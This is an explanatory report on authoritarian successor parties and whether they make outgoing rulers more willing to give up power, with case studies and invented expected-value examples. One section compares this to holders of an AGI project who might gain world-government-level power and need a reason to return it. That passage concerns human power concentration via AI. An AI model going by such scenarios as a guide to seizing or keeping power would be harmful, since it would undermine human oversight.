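# Authoritarian successor parties as a way for outgoing rulers to keep influence

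## What these parties are and why rulers fear leaving office

An authoritarian successor party is a political party that emerges from a dictatorship and operates after the country has become a democracy. The political scientist James Loxton gave this definition in *Authoritarian Successor Parties* (2015) and developed it in *Authoritarian Successor Parties Worldwide* (2016). Nearly three-quarters of the countries that democratized between 1974 and 2010 produced a sizeable one. Rulers who expect such a party to preserve some of their influence through elections may give up power more readily than rulers who expect to lose everything.

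### Loxton's definition

An authoritarian successor party is a party that came out of an authoritarian regime and operates after the transition to democracy.

The condition about timing rules out any party that still governs a dictatorship, even one that holds elections with real opponents on the ballot. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) won election after election during its decades in power, but Loxton classes it as an authoritarian ruling party until the transition of 2000 and as a successor party only from then on, although the organization was the same. The ruling party of a dictatorship can use coercion, fraud and state resources to win, so its results are poor evidence of how many people would freely choose it. A successor party has to win votes without those tools. If it wins office democratically and its leader then shuts democracy down from inside the government,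 Loxton stops counting it as a successor party.

A party can meet the condition about origins in two ways. Former ruling parties, such as Indonesia's Golkar, were the dictatorship's official party and survived the transition, sometimes under a new name. Reactive successor parties, such as Chile's Independent Democratic Union (UDI), are new parties that senior regime figures create when they expect a transition or shortly after one. Senior figures are heads of state, ministers and key members of the security services. Loxton excludes a Guatemalan party whose founder had run the state tourism institute under military rule, because long dictatorships employ many people and a looser rule would include much of the political class. He also excludes parties whose founders had joined the opposition before the transition.

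The definition depends on a party's origins. It doesn't require the party to defend the dictatorship's record or look after the people who ran it. Some successor parties embrace the past and others distance themselves from it, so a party can meet the definition and still be of little use to the rulers who hoped it would protect them.

This report refers repeatedly to three parties. Golkar was the official party of Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia until 1998. By the time Loxton wrote in 2016, it had held cabinet posts in democratic coalition governments but had not won the presidency. Hardline supporters of General Augusto Pinochet founded the UDI in 1983, during a crisis that they feared would end in democracy. According to New Mandala's *Is a weak USDP good for Myanmar?*, Myanmar's Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) began in 1993 as the military regime's mass organization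 and registered as a party in 2010. The article treats the USDP as a successor party and traces its heavy defeat in 2015.

The USDP was a successor party before the 2021 coup, but by Loxton's rule it is now the party of a military-backed regime. The army seized power that year, and the USDP then won over 80 percent of the races in an election with no legitimate opposition, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, became president in April 2026, according to ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026).

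### What rulers stand to lose

Rulers fear leaving office because of what they expect to lose. They immediately lose the position and the staff, residence and deference that come with it. They often lose income too, because in many dictatorships the contracts, licences and monopolies that make the elite rich depend on political control. They may also lose on policy if the next government taxes their allies, redistributes land or cuts the military budget. Finally, they may lose their personal safety and their legal immunity, which would expose them to trial for killings or theft.

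Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, measured how often outgoing dictators were punished in transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. They counted a leader as punished if exile, prison or death followed within a year of leaving office. Of the 113 leaders who were the last to rule before a transition, 19 (17 percent) were punished. Among all leaders who had held power within a year of the transition, 34 of 145 (23 percent) were.

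The one-year window probably makes leaving office look safer than it is, because it misses later punishment. Albertus and Menaldo chose it so that a leader's conduct in retirement would not affect the results. Their data list Pinochet, who left the presidency in 1990, as unpunished, although British police arrested him in 1998. The former dictators in their study lived for about 16 years after office on average, so many could have been punished long after the first year. On the other hand, the study counts exile as a punishment, and some rulers have found it comfortable enough. Staying in office is also dangerous. Earlier research that Albertus and Menaldo cite found that new dictatorships punish ousted leaders more often than democracies do. A ruler therefore has to weigh the risk of punishment after leaving against the chance of a coup.

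Members of a regime face different risks when it gives up power, though. The ruler is often old and has the most to fear from a court, since the orders carry the ruler's name. The army will outlast any ruler. Its officers care about budgets, control over promotions and immunity for their own ranks, and they keep their weapons after the handover, so they can threaten to retake power. Albertus and Menaldo expect that threat to fade with time, which gives officers a reason to want legal protections too. Civilian allies, meaning ministers, party officials and business owners, worry more about property, policy and their next job. Many can have a second career under democracy, and some will do better once the ruler has gone.

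Myanmar shows how the interests of a ruler and his party can diverge even when their side is winning. After the latest election, Dunant (2026), in *Myanmar's "election" reveals hairline cracks in military rule*, expected the USDP to protect the military and its associates, but thought it unclear how far that matched Min Aung Hlaing's own ambitions. Min Aung Hlaing did not lead the party, whose majority gave it a large say over who became president, but he still won the presidency. He officially joined the party only around its September congress, which re-elected Khin Yi as chair, as DVB reported in *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026). Anyone planning an exit around a party has to consider whose risks of leaving office it reduces, because good electoral prospects for former ministers do little for a general whom voters would not forgive.

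### The commitment problem

Opponents who want rulers to step down can promise not to punish them if they do. Albertus and Menaldo explain why rulers so often refuse this offer.

While rulers still command the army and the police, their opponents need their consent to a handover, and so have every reason to promise them safety. After the handover, the opponents hold the offices and the budget. They need nothing more from the old rulers, and they may gain votes by putting them on trial or seizing their assets. The old rulers cannot punish them for breaking the promise, because they gave up most of their means of doing so when they gave up power. Rulers can foresee this before they sign anything, so they stay, and the country may get a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

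Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 50, a safe retirement at 70 and prison at 0. The ruler prefers a safe retirement to staying in power, so a deal with the opponents is possible. But the ruler should accept it only if the chance that they keep their word is above 50/70, or about 71 percent. At 60 percent, the expected value of leaving is only 42, so the ruler stays.

The opponents may break their promise even if they meant it when they made it, because their incentive to keep it changes afterward.

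Democracy makes a promise not to prosecute even harder to trust, because a party that took no part in the talks can win an election five or ten years later. Its leaders promised nothing and gained nothing from the deal, and by then the fear of a return to dictatorship may have faded. Albertus and Menaldo think these newcomers have the strongest incentive to prosecute. Even an opposition leader who keeps every promise cannot bind them. Foreign courts are not bound by the deal either, and Pinochet was arrested in London on a Spanish warrant.

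Some political scientists have concluded that deals of this sort are close to worthless because nobody can enforce them after the transition. Albertus and Menaldo accept that enforcement is a real problem but argue that rulers have solved it in many transitions by keeping some form of power that does not depend on their opponents' goodwill.

### Gaddafi's refusal to leave Libya

Albertus and Menaldo open with the case of Muammar Gaddafi, in which negotiators came close to a deal for him to give up power. An uprising against his 42-year rule began in February 2011, and NATO aircraft began bombing his forces in March. On 27 April, the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Støre, brought the two sides together in an Oslo hotel room (Dyke and Piper 2021, *The secret talks that nearly saved Gaddafi*). An aide to Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam represented the regime, and a senior figure in the rebels'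 National Transitional Council represented the opposition. The negotiators eventually settled on a draft under which Gaddafi would give up power and leave politics while state institutions stayed in place.

According to Støre's biographer, Staale Wig, people in Gaddafi's family and in the legal apparatus supported the draft. They could expect to keep living in Libya under a surviving state. But the talks stalled over the future of Gaddafi himself, who refused to leave the country. Wig told Norwegian broadcasting, in an interview reported by NewsInEnglish.no, that the sides could not agree on where Gaddafi would go or what he could take with him, and that Gaddafi turned down several offers of exile.

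Neither of his ways out was safe. If he stayed in Libya as a private citizen, his life would depend on the rebels, including armed groups not represented at the Oslo talks. Støre concedes that nobody knows whether the more extreme rebels would have accepted the deal. If he went abroad, he would depend on his hosts. The political scientist Barbara Walter reviewed his possible destinations the week after his death. France, Britain, Venezuela and many others had ratified the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), so moving there would have been much like turning himself in. The United States and Saudi Arabia had not ratified it but would not take him. Cuba, Zimbabwe and Sudan were possible, but he could rely on their promises only as long as their own regimes lasted.

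Earlier dictators could more easily retire abroad. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, found that leaders who had presided over mass atrocities used to go into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest and the ICC's creation, they have been about six times less likely to do so. Krcmaric also points out that the prospect of losing a comfortable exile gives rulers a reason not to commit atrocities, but this does not help persuade a ruler who has already committed them to leave office.

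The commitment problem only partly explains Gaddafi's case. Walter suspects that an exaggerated love of power and risk also played a part. Støre blames France and Britain for showing no interest in a settlement, while David Cameron, then the British prime minister, maintained that he had pushed for one and that Gaddafi was unwilling. The arrest warrant cannot account for the trouble in Oslo, since the ICC issued it on 27 June, two months after the first meeting. Still, the only point the negotiators could not settle would have required Gaddafi to trust other people with his life.

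Rebel fighters captured Gaddafi in Sirte that October, and he was dead within hours. The interim prime minister said he had been caught in crossfire. MERIP's *Was the Libya Intervention Necessary* (2011) cites witnesses who contradicted him, including a local commander who admitted that "over-enthusiastic" fighters had taken matters into their own hands. If the commander was right, no agreement signed in Oslo could have restrained the men who killed Gaddafi.

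### AGI projects and their holders

A similar problem could arise outside politics, for the holders of a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the people and bodies that control it, whether founders, directors, shareholders or governments. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. (The research group Forethought uses a stricter test in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which requires AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks at lower cost than human workers.) Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under the proposed structure, a trust would elect most of the board and a company belonging to the seven co-founders would have 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class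 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. What would make holders hand over control matters because of how much power they might gain. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the argument that a few people in command of an AGI that obeyed them could dominate everyone else, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds a scenario it describes as speculative, in which AI progress is so fast and concentrated that the first successful project becomes a de facto world government and can choose whether to give power back. If that happened, the holders would need a reason to give it back, and they would have to ask, as Gaddafi did, what would become of them afterwards.

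## Whether a party makes leaving safer for rulers

A ruler under pressure to give up power weighs the dangers of leaving against those of staying. A successor party can make leaving safer, because the ruler's allies may win votes and seats after the handover and use them to defend the old elite. But the party can also help the ruler stay in office, so having one does not guarantee that the ruler will leave.

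### The ruler's choice as a comparison of expected values

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that staying is worth 100 to a ruler who survives in office and −100 to one whom opponents overthrow. If the chance of survival is s, the expected value of staying is 100s − 100(1 − s), or 200s − 100. Staying is therefore worth 0 to a ruler with a 50 percent chance of survival and 50 to one with a 75 percent chance.

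Now suppose the ruler leaves without a party. There is a 60 percent chance that the opponents keep their promises and allow a quiet retirement, worth 40, and a 40 percent chance that they put the ruler on trial or do worse, worth −60. The expected value of leaving is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, so leaving is better than staying only if s is below 50 percent.

Leaving with a party has three possible outcomes:

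| What happens to the party | Chance | Value to the ruler | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wins office | 40% | 70 | 28 |
| It becomes a strong opposition | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| It collapses | 20% | −60 | −12 |
| Expected value of leaving | | | 32 |

Setting 200s − 100 equal to 32 gives s = 0.66. With the party, leaving is therefore better for rulers whose chance of survival is below 66 percent, up from 50 percent without it. The party changes the decision only for rulers between those two figures, because those below 50 percent would have left anyway and those above 66 percent still prefer to stay.

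The party does not give a ruler who is sure of surviving a reason to leave, because staying is worth 100 and leaving at most 70. Even a party certain to win the first free election would raise the break-even point, the chance of survival below which leaving is the better choice, only to 85 percent.

Michael Miller, a political scientist at George Washington University, guessed in a 2021 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization*, that Vladimir Putin would probably win a free presidential election in Russia and that the Chinese Communist Party would almost certainly win a free national election in China. But they would also have to win later elections, perhaps during an economic crisis, and they would lose some of the tools they use to push policies through. Miller concluded that confidence in winning is not enough for rulers to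 democratize, and that they also need to see their hold on power weakening.

Miller counted 139 transitions to democracy since 1800. Roughly 100 closely followed a violent event such as a coup or civil war. In 37, the ruling party allowed democratization and later won power again. Ten cases belong to both groups. Miller treats the later victory as a sign that the party expected to win when it allowed democratization. This is a reasonable proxy, but it leaves out parties that expected to win and then lost, so the 37 cases cannot show how often such expectations are correct.

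In the invented example, most of the party's value comes from reducing the chance of a disaster. If the party could never win office but had an 80 percent chance of becoming a strong opposition, leaving would still be worth 20, and the break-even point would be 60 percent. The risk of collapse matters more than the chance of victory. If that risk rose from 20 to 50 percent, with the rest split evenly between victory and opposition, leaving would be worth −2.5, slightly less than leaving with no party.

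### Why votes and seats protect better than promises

A promise of immunity is weak protection for an outgoing ruler because the people who made it can withdraw it once they hold power. Wright and Escribà-Folch (2011) argue in *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* that a party protects the old elite better because it affects who holds power in the new democracy.

If a former ruling party wins 40 percent of the seats in the first freely elected parliament and constitutional amendments require a two-thirds majority, it can block any amendment that would remove its founders' immunity. It can also offer to support a minority government in return for restraint toward its leaders. Because the party might win the next election and retaliate if its leaders had been imprisoned, opponents have a reason to keep promises they would otherwise break.

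Legislative seats also help against newcomers who took no part in the original deal, because the newcomers still need a majority to pass a law against the old rulers. And a successor party can win new seats at every election, whereas the army's threat to retake power tends to fade.

Voters can take this protection away at any election, and it does not bind foreign courts. It also works better for some members of the old regime than for others. Many legislators left ARENA, the party of Brazil's military regime, after 1985, and the party collapsed, but Wright and Escribà-Folch point out that these legislators often found places in other parties. Politicians with a local following could do that, but a retired general without one would have had more trouble.

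Tanaka (2016), in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, accepts that rulers may not trust a promise of safe retirement that no third party enforces, and says they ask instead for an immunity clause in the constitution, a pact with the opposition or a new post in government. General Wojciech Jaruzelski of Poland negotiated with the opposition, held a competitive election in 1989 and became president under the new arrangements. Pinochet had a Senate seat for life, with immunity, under a constitution his own regime wrote, but these protections failed him in the end.

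A party can use its seats to help enforce promises made to an outgoing ruler, without a judge or foreign guarantor having to step in. But the ruler then has to trust the party. Boix and Svolik (2009) describe a commitment problem inside dictatorships, where no independent authority can guarantee that the dictator and his allies will divide the spoils as they agreed. A retired ruler has a similar problem with former allies who now run for office and may find the connection embarrassing. The ruler is relying on their promises instead of promises from opponents. Former allies share at least some of the ruler's interests, but they may still have good reasons to break their promises.

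### Dominant-party, military and personalist regimes

How much a party can do for an outgoing ruler depends on who ran the dictatorship. In *Authoritarian Breakdown*, Geddes (2004) distinguishes regimes where a single party controls access to office and policy, regimes where a group of officers decides who will rule, and personalist regimes, where everything depends on one leader's discretion. Many dictatorships mix these types.

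In a dominant-party regime, the elite consists of politicians whose work is already fairly close to election campaigning. Their party has branches, candidates and a name that voters know. Mexico's PRI lost the presidency in 2000 but won the largest share of the vote for the lower house in 2003, before coming third in the 2006 presidential election. However, Wright and Escribà-Folch note that most dominant parties in sub-Saharan Africa fared badly after the transition.

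Military officers can also leave power by returning to the barracks. Geddes argues that most professional officers care more about the survival and unity of the army than about holding office. She models their decision as a coordination game. Some officers want to govern and others would rather not, but almost all would accept either choice to avoid splitting the army. Once enough of them want to leave, the others have good reason to follow, since a faction that tried to rule alone might have to fight its own colleagues. Officers keep their careers and weapons after the handover, so they need a party less.

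A friendly party can still be useful to outgoing military rulers. In South Korea, their chosen candidate, Roh Tae-woo, won a fair presidential election. The political scientist Aurel Croissant, whom Wright and Escribà-Folch cite, credits Roh with personally guaranteeing the military's interests and status. Venezuela's 1958 election went less well for its officers. They expected Wolfgang Larrazábal to win, and a pre-election survey predicted that he would, but Rómulo Betancourt won with 47 percent of the vote.

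Personalist rulers have the fewest good options. They may have created a party, but it makes no decisions of its own, and their supporters depend on them for jobs and profits. Geddes expects such rulers to answer opposition with repression rather than negotiation, so their regimes are the most likely to end in bloodshed. A safe exit is therefore especially valuable to them, but a party is especially unlikely to provide it. Some such parties have still done well in elections. In 2004, the party of Jerry Rawlings's former regime finished a strong second in Ghana, and Malawi's former ruling party won.

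Regime type is only a rough guide to a party's strength, though. In *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule*, Kavasoglu (2022) used expert ratings to build an index of ruling-party strength. A party scores highly if its leaders make decisions collectively, its elite is united and its organization extends into towns and villages. The median score was 0.90 in party-based regimes, 0.06 in personalist regimes and −0.08 in military ones. But the groups overlapped a lot, and some personalist rulers had parties as strong as the typical party in a party-based regime.

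Geddes's account gives reason to doubt that a party will persuade rulers to leave. Unlike military officers, party officials have no barracks to return to. Rival factions in a single-party regime usually do better by sharing office than by letting the regime fall, so they have strong reasons to stay united and remain in power. The elites with the best electoral prospects may therefore be the most determined to keep power.

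### Wright and Escribà-Folch's test

Wright and Escribà-Folch tested their argument on authoritarian regimes in 108 countries between 1946 and 2002. They modelled two ways a regime could end, in a transition to democracy or to another dictatorship. The distinction matters because about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another, as Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*.

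The main difficulty was that rulers choose their institutions. A dictator who expects trouble may create a party in response, and a simple comparison would make the party look like the cause of the trouble. To deal with this, Wright and Escribà-Folch first predicted which parties and legislatures each regime would have from other characteristics of the country. They then used these predictions, rather than the actual institutions, to estimate the chance of each kind of transition. Their controls included income, recent economic growth and the Cold War.

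The data recorded each country's institutions on 31 December, so a dictatorship that fell in June would have appeared with the parties of the democracy that replaced it. The recording date alone would then have created a link between parties and democratization. To avoid this, they used the previous year's institutions for years with a transition.

Regimes with legislatures were less likely to give way to another dictatorship, while regimes with parties were more likely to democratize. Wright and Escribà-Folch infer that parties, even those that rulers create to control threats from inside the regime, help the elite protect its interests under democracy and so make the elite less reluctant to leave power. Kavasoglu notes that Albertus and Menaldo later also credited legislatures and strong bureaucracies with this protective role, because these institutions help outgoing elites shape the new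 ones.

The size of the effect depends on the number of parties. In a second model, of non-personalist regimes, the estimated annual chance of democratization was 0.6 percent with no parties, 0.8 percent with one and 3.1 percent with several. At these rates, about 6 percent of regimes with no parties would democratize over ten years, compared with 8 percent of those with one and 27 percent of those with several.

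This pattern only partly fits the exit guarantee argument. If rulers leave because they have a party to protect them, the first party should make a large difference, yet it adds only 0.2 percentage points a year. Most of the increase comes when other parties exist alongside it. One explanation is that a ruling party learns how to campaign and gets some idea of its support by facing rivals. But opposition parties may also cause the increase by organizing pressure on the regime, or rulers who allow them may already have been more willing to leave. Counting parties cannot distinguish between these explanations. The estimate for military regimes is less precise because the data contain far fewer observations of them than of dominant-party regimes.

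Wright and Escribà-Folch also examined what happened to the dictators themselves, using data on whether a leader went into exile, went to prison or died within a year of losing power. Kavasoglu cites their work for the conclusion that rulers who cling to a failing regime are often removed by force, which makes punishment more likely and leaves them less able to influence what comes next. This strengthens the case for leaving early when a regime is in trouble, but it has more to do with how rulers leave than with the party.

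Tanaka's study tests more directly whether rulers can make their own exit safer. It starts from an earlier finding that 47 percent of the dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 faced exile, prison or death. This is roughly twice the highest rate that Albertus and Menaldo found for transitions to democracy, although the two samples cover different periods and groups of leaders. Tanaka asked whether dictators who held a competitive election did better than those who did not. An election counted as competitive if it allowed opposition, more than one legal party and a choice of candidates, even if it was not fair. Autocracies held 136 such elections between 1960 and 2004.

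Rulers who hold elections may differ from other rulers in ways that also affect their safety. Tanaka therefore reweighted the comparison group so that its measured characteristics matched those of the rulers who held elections. Rulers who had held a competitive election were still more likely to leave office safely, whatever the type of regime. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia, for example, lost the election he allowed in 1991 and was neither executed nor exiled. The protection is far from complete, however. Ferdinand Marcos lost power after the Philippine election of 1986 and went into exile in Hawaii.

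Tanaka attributes the result to legitimacy and bargaining. Domestic opponents and foreign governments find it harder to punish a ruler who has allowed voters a choice, partly because they want other dictators to do the same. A ruler can also demand immunity or a new post in exchange for calling the election. Neither mechanism requires a successor party, and Tanaka argues that elections help even in regimes without political parties. Wright and Escribà-Folch's figures could therefore mean that the experience of competition protects rulers as much as the party does. However, reweighting cannot remove unmeasured differences between rulers, and those who already had reason to expect a quiet retirement may have been more willing to risk an election.

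### How a party can also keep a ruler in power

A good deal of evidence indicates that ruling parties prolong dictatorships. Boix and Svolik explain that few dictators control enough resources to govern alone, so they share power with notables, and parties and similar bodies help keep that arrangement stable. Miller (2020), in *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, covered every ruling party in the world from 1940 to 2015 and confirmed that they stabilize autocracies. In Wright and Escribà-Folch's data, party-based regimes had an average age of 20 years, compared with 12 for personalist regimes and 7 for military ones.

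In the invented example, staying is worth 20 to a ruler with a 60 percent chance of survival. Leaving is worth 0 without a party and 32 with one, so the ruler leaves only if there is a party. But if the party also raises the chance of survival to 70 percent, staying is worth 40 and the ruler stays. Each percentage point of extra survival adds 2 to the value of staying, so an increase of 16 points adds 32, which cancels the whole benefit of the party as an exit guarantee.

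How much a party helps a ruler stay in power probably depends on who threatens them. According to The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow*, parties and legislatures reduce the risk of coups in which one insider replaces another, but not of coups that aim to replace the whole regime. People who plot the second kind usually have no share in these institutions and may resent them. If so, a party makes staying more attractive to a ruler who mainly fears ambitious colleagues. It offers less protection to a ruler who fears officers excluded from these institutions, which gives that ruler more reason to use the party to leave office.

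In *Autocratic Ruling Parties During Regime Transitions*, Kavasoglu tried to separate the two effects by studying 161 ruling parties between 1970 and 2015. The parties went through 96 regime changes. In 25 of them, the incumbents introduced the main democratic reforms. The other 71 included coups, civil wars, mass protests, foreign interventions and elections that incumbents unexpectedly lost.

The first stage of the statistical model estimated the chance that a regime would end, and the second estimated the chance that, if it did, the incumbents would lead the way to democracy. Estimating the stages together allowed for unmeasured factors, such as the incumbents' plans, that might affect both. Kavasoglu found that strong parties made regimes less likely to end, but made incumbents more likely to lead a transition to democracy when they did end.

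Kavasoglu treats the regime as a group whose members may disagree. Some may want to negotiate while hardliners want to fight, and the hardliners can remove a ruler who concedes too much. A party with working collective bodies gives the two sides somewhere to reach a deal and check that everyone keeps to it. Unity within the party also matters, because defectors can help the opposition take control of the transition. A party with good electoral prospects but constant infighting might therefore do little to help a ruler leave safely.

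The two findings do not establish that strong parties lead to more voluntary transitions overall. Suppose regimes with weak parties have a 4 percent chance of ending each year, and incumbents lead one in five of the resulting transitions to democracy. Regimes with strong parties have a 2 percent chance of ending, but incumbents lead two in five. Both groups then have the same yearly chance of an incumbent-led transition, 0.8 percent. In this example, a strong party would increase the share of transitions that incumbents lead without making voluntary exits more common. That larger share may still matter to someone advising a ruler whose regime is already in trouble.

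Twenty-five incumbent-led transitions is also a small sample. Kavasoglu controlled for the origins of each party, in case the conditions that produced strong parties also produced orderly transitions. Kavasoglu also used the average strength of ruling parties in the region to predict the strength of each country's party. This works only if the strength of neighbouring parties has no other connection with how a regime ends. Kavasoglu considers such a connection unlikely, but Eastern Europe gives some reason to doubt this. Communist parties had the highest strength scores of any group, and those in Eastern Europe lost power within a few years of one another as Soviet control collapsed.

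Party strength also takes time to build. In Kavasoglu's data, parties founded by sitting dictators had a median strength score of 0.55, compared with 1.58 for communist parties. Kavasoglu also cites evidence from Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) that regimes with parties created by their own rulers are less likely to survive an economic crisis. A ruler who founds a party only when the regime is in danger will probably get a weak one that is less able to hold the elite together during a negotiated exit.

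## Estimating how many votes the party will win

The example in the previous section used invented probabilities that the party would win office, become a strong opposition or collapse. Rulers making the real decision need estimates based on at least some evidence. They can start with how earlier successor parties performed, then adjust the estimate for the features of their own party and regime.

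### How often successor parties have succeeded

Loxton counted 65 countries that became democracies between 1974 and 2010. In 47 of them (72 percent), a successor party won at least 10 percent in a national election after the transition. In 36 (55 percent), one won the presidency or the prime minister's office.

He took the transitions from a dataset by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, which covers countries with at least a million inhabitants. He kept countries where democracy later collapsed, because including only lasting democracies would have skewed the results. But he dropped six countries, including Russia and Zambia, because democracy collapsed there before any free national election after the transition year. He also excluded some parties with links to a dictatorship. One was the National Party of Honduras, which had a long history before it joined a military regime for less than ten years.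 He assumed that this older past mattered more to its identity. Another was Slovakia's Smer, which appeared more than one election cycle after the transition, when its leaders had probably already made names for themselves under democracy.

Loxton did not count cabinet posts as a return to power, since a junior coalition partner may have very few voters. Indonesia is therefore not among the 36, although Golkar sat in several governments. Loxton also excluded the Congolese Party of Labour, which retook power in a civil war. Parties that never lost office could still qualify, as Montenegro's former communists did by continuing to win elections.

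Loxton's percentages are for countries, and five of the 47 produced two prominent successor parties each. Chile is one of the 36 because National Renewal (RN), a party that former regime figures founded with right-leaning democrats, won the presidency in 2010, while the UDI only joined the cabinet. The estimated chance of any single party winning the top office should therefore be somewhat below 55 percent.

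Miller (2019), in *Don't Call It a Comeback*, followed 84 ruling parties of former dictatorships through 2015. He found 41 transitions since 1940 after which the party survived and won power. If each transition involved a different party, 49 percent of the parties won power after a transition.

The two counts differ mainly in what they include. Miller's count starts 34 years earlier than Loxton's and covers only parties that ruled under the dictatorship. Loxton also includes reactive parties, which adds successes that Miller leaves out. For example, former ministers of the Franco regime founded Spain's People's Party in 1976, and it won national office 20 years later. But Loxton's 65 countries also include some whose dictatorships left no party, which lowers his rate without affecting Miller's. The similarity between 55 and 49 percent is therefore partly a coincidence.

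Miller's 41 cases also differ from the 37 in the previous section, which come from his later book. Miller explains in *Research Interests* that the book looks at established ruling parties that democratized through elections. That narrower definition probably explains why it includes fewer cases over a much longer period.

A party's survival can matter to a former ruler even if the party doesn't win office. In *Consequences of Electoral Openings on Authoritarian Political Parties*, Smith (2015) studied 136 parties from 105 regimes and distinguished survival (continuing to contest elections) from success (winning office). Parties that had been central to the old regime tended to survive whether or not they won, while those that had played only a supporting role needed to keep winning to last. The Czech Communists survived for almost 25 years with little hope of governing, and such a party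 can still use its seats to bargain for its founders.

### Why the rates can mislead

Of the 47 countries in Loxton's sample with a prominent authoritarian successor party, 77 percent elected one to the top office. That figure applies only to a party that has already shown it can win votes, because it excludes countries where the rulers founded no national party or their party failed almost at once. Greece and Argentina, for example, count as failures in his full sample of 65 countries but are not among the 47. In Loxton's account, the generals who ruled Greece until 1974 and Argentina until 1983 did not found a national party because they knew it would have no chance. Benin is also excluded because its ruling party collapsed during the transition.

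Some regimes are missing from both datasets because their rulers expected to lose and never allowed a free election. Miller said in the interview with Democracy Paradox that ruling parties which choose to democratize through elections regain power in the vast majority of cases. But that success rate is a poor guide for a ruler who lacks their confidence, because he would probably do worse than they did if he left.

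Loxton's 10 percent threshold is also low for someone who wants protection. The Philippines met the threshold because Imelda Marcos, Ferdinand Marcos's widow, won just over 10 percent in the 1992 presidential election, although the party did badly in every legislative election. A party needs more than a third of the seats to block constitutional amendments under a two-thirds rule.

Finally, a return to office can take a long time, as these cases from Loxton's list illustrate:

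| Party | Old regime lost power | Party won the top office | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian Socialist Party | 1990 | 1994 | 4 |
| Democratic Revolutionary Party, Panama | 1989 | 1994 | 5 |
| Kuomintang, Taiwan | 2000 | 2008 | 8 |
| PRI, Mexico | 2000 | 2012 | 12 |
| Sandinistas, Nicaragua | 1990 | 2006 | 16 |
| RN, Chile | 1990 | 2010 | 20 |

Pinochet died in 2006, so RN's victory came too late to help him. A ruler who fears prosecution needs the party to be strong in the first few parliaments, when the evidence is fresh and the victims' families are pressing for trials.

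However, the danger does not always pass after those years. Efraín Ríos Montt, who ruled Guatemala as dictator in 1982 and 1983, later founded a successor party and sat in Congress, which gave him immunity from prosecution. He lost his seat after the party did badly in the 2011 election. A court then convicted him of genocide, although the Constitutional Court soon overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. A forecaster would count his party as a success because it won the presidency in 1999, but its support fell while he still needed immunity.

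### Inheritance and baggage

Many voters support these parties because they liked something about the dictatorship. Miller told Democracy Paradox that a long-serving ruling party also has most of the country's experienced politicians, who know how to run a government and write a bill. Loxton uses the term "authoritarian inheritance" for the assets that a successor party takes over from the old regime, and he distinguishes five kinds.

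One source of votes is the party's brand, the image voters form of it by watching it over time. When Mexico's PRI lost power in 2000, 38 percent of the population identified with it, more than with the two main opposition parties combined. Loxton thinks such loyalty usually comes less from ideology than from goals that nearly everyone shares, such as growth, low inflation and public order.

A party may also inherit a local organization, even one that had nothing to do with elections. The founders of El Salvador's Nationalist Republican Alliance built the party on a paramilitary network that the military regime had used for spying, torture and killings. They turned the network into a nationwide organization for mobilizing voters.

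Patronage networks, in which politicians exchange material benefits for votes, can survive a transition if the people who run them join the successor party. Under Pinochet, military-appointed mayors handed out goods in poor urban districts. Many later joined the UDI and brought their followers with them.

A party can get money from friendly businesses or from businesses it owns. Taiwan's Kuomintang owned hundreds of properties and companies, making it the island's sixth-largest conglomerate, so it could pay for much of its own campaigning.

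Loxton is more tentative about cohesion, the tendency of a party's leaders to stay together in a crisis. He suggests that a shared history of violent struggle helps, and that this may be why the party that led Cape Verde to independence avoided a serious split after democratization. A dominant leader can also hold a party together, but usually only while that leader is there. Bolivia's Nationalist Democratic Action put its founder, the former dictator Hugo Banzer, back in the presidency in 1997 and collapsed after he died in 2002.

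The same past also leaves the party with authoritarian baggage. Argentina's last military regime killed many of its citizens, lost a war to Britain, and presided over hyperinflation and a shrinking economy. But baggage can hurt a party less in some parts of a country than in others, so a national average can hide strong local support. In the province of Tucumán, where guerrillas had been especially strong, General Antonio Domingo Bussi crushed them with great brutality as military governor. Under democracy he campaigned as a champion of order, and voters elected him governor.

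An inherited brand may fade as the voters who remember the old regime die. In South Korea's 2012 presidential election, older voters were more likely to choose Park Geun-hye, whose father, Park Chung-hee, had been the country's military ruler. The brand should therefore help most in the first elections, when a former ruler most needs it, but memories of killings and corruption are also freshest then.

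### What predicts success

Miller used his data on the 84 parties to test which features predicted their later fortunes. Parties did better if they had experience with a broad policy programme, a strong organization and a record of policy success. They also did better where the new democracy's institutions put new parties and politicians at a disadvantage. He concluded that success depends on carrying the advantages of a ruling party into democracy, whereas earlier theories had emphasized radical reinvention or a history of struggle as outsiders. (He also found that these parties' success harms democracy.)

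In the country studies that Loxton reviews, the most obvious influence on a successor party's vote is the dictatorship's own record. Taiwan's economy grew by an average of 8.8 percent a year between 1953 and 1986, and the Kuomintang could also claim to have protected the island from China. A regime may also gain support from what it opposed. Franco took power through a civil war and Pinochet after a period of severe polarization, so their supporters could believe that the regime had saved the country. The earlier socialist parties were still powerful after both transitions, which gave those supporters another reason to vote for a successor party.

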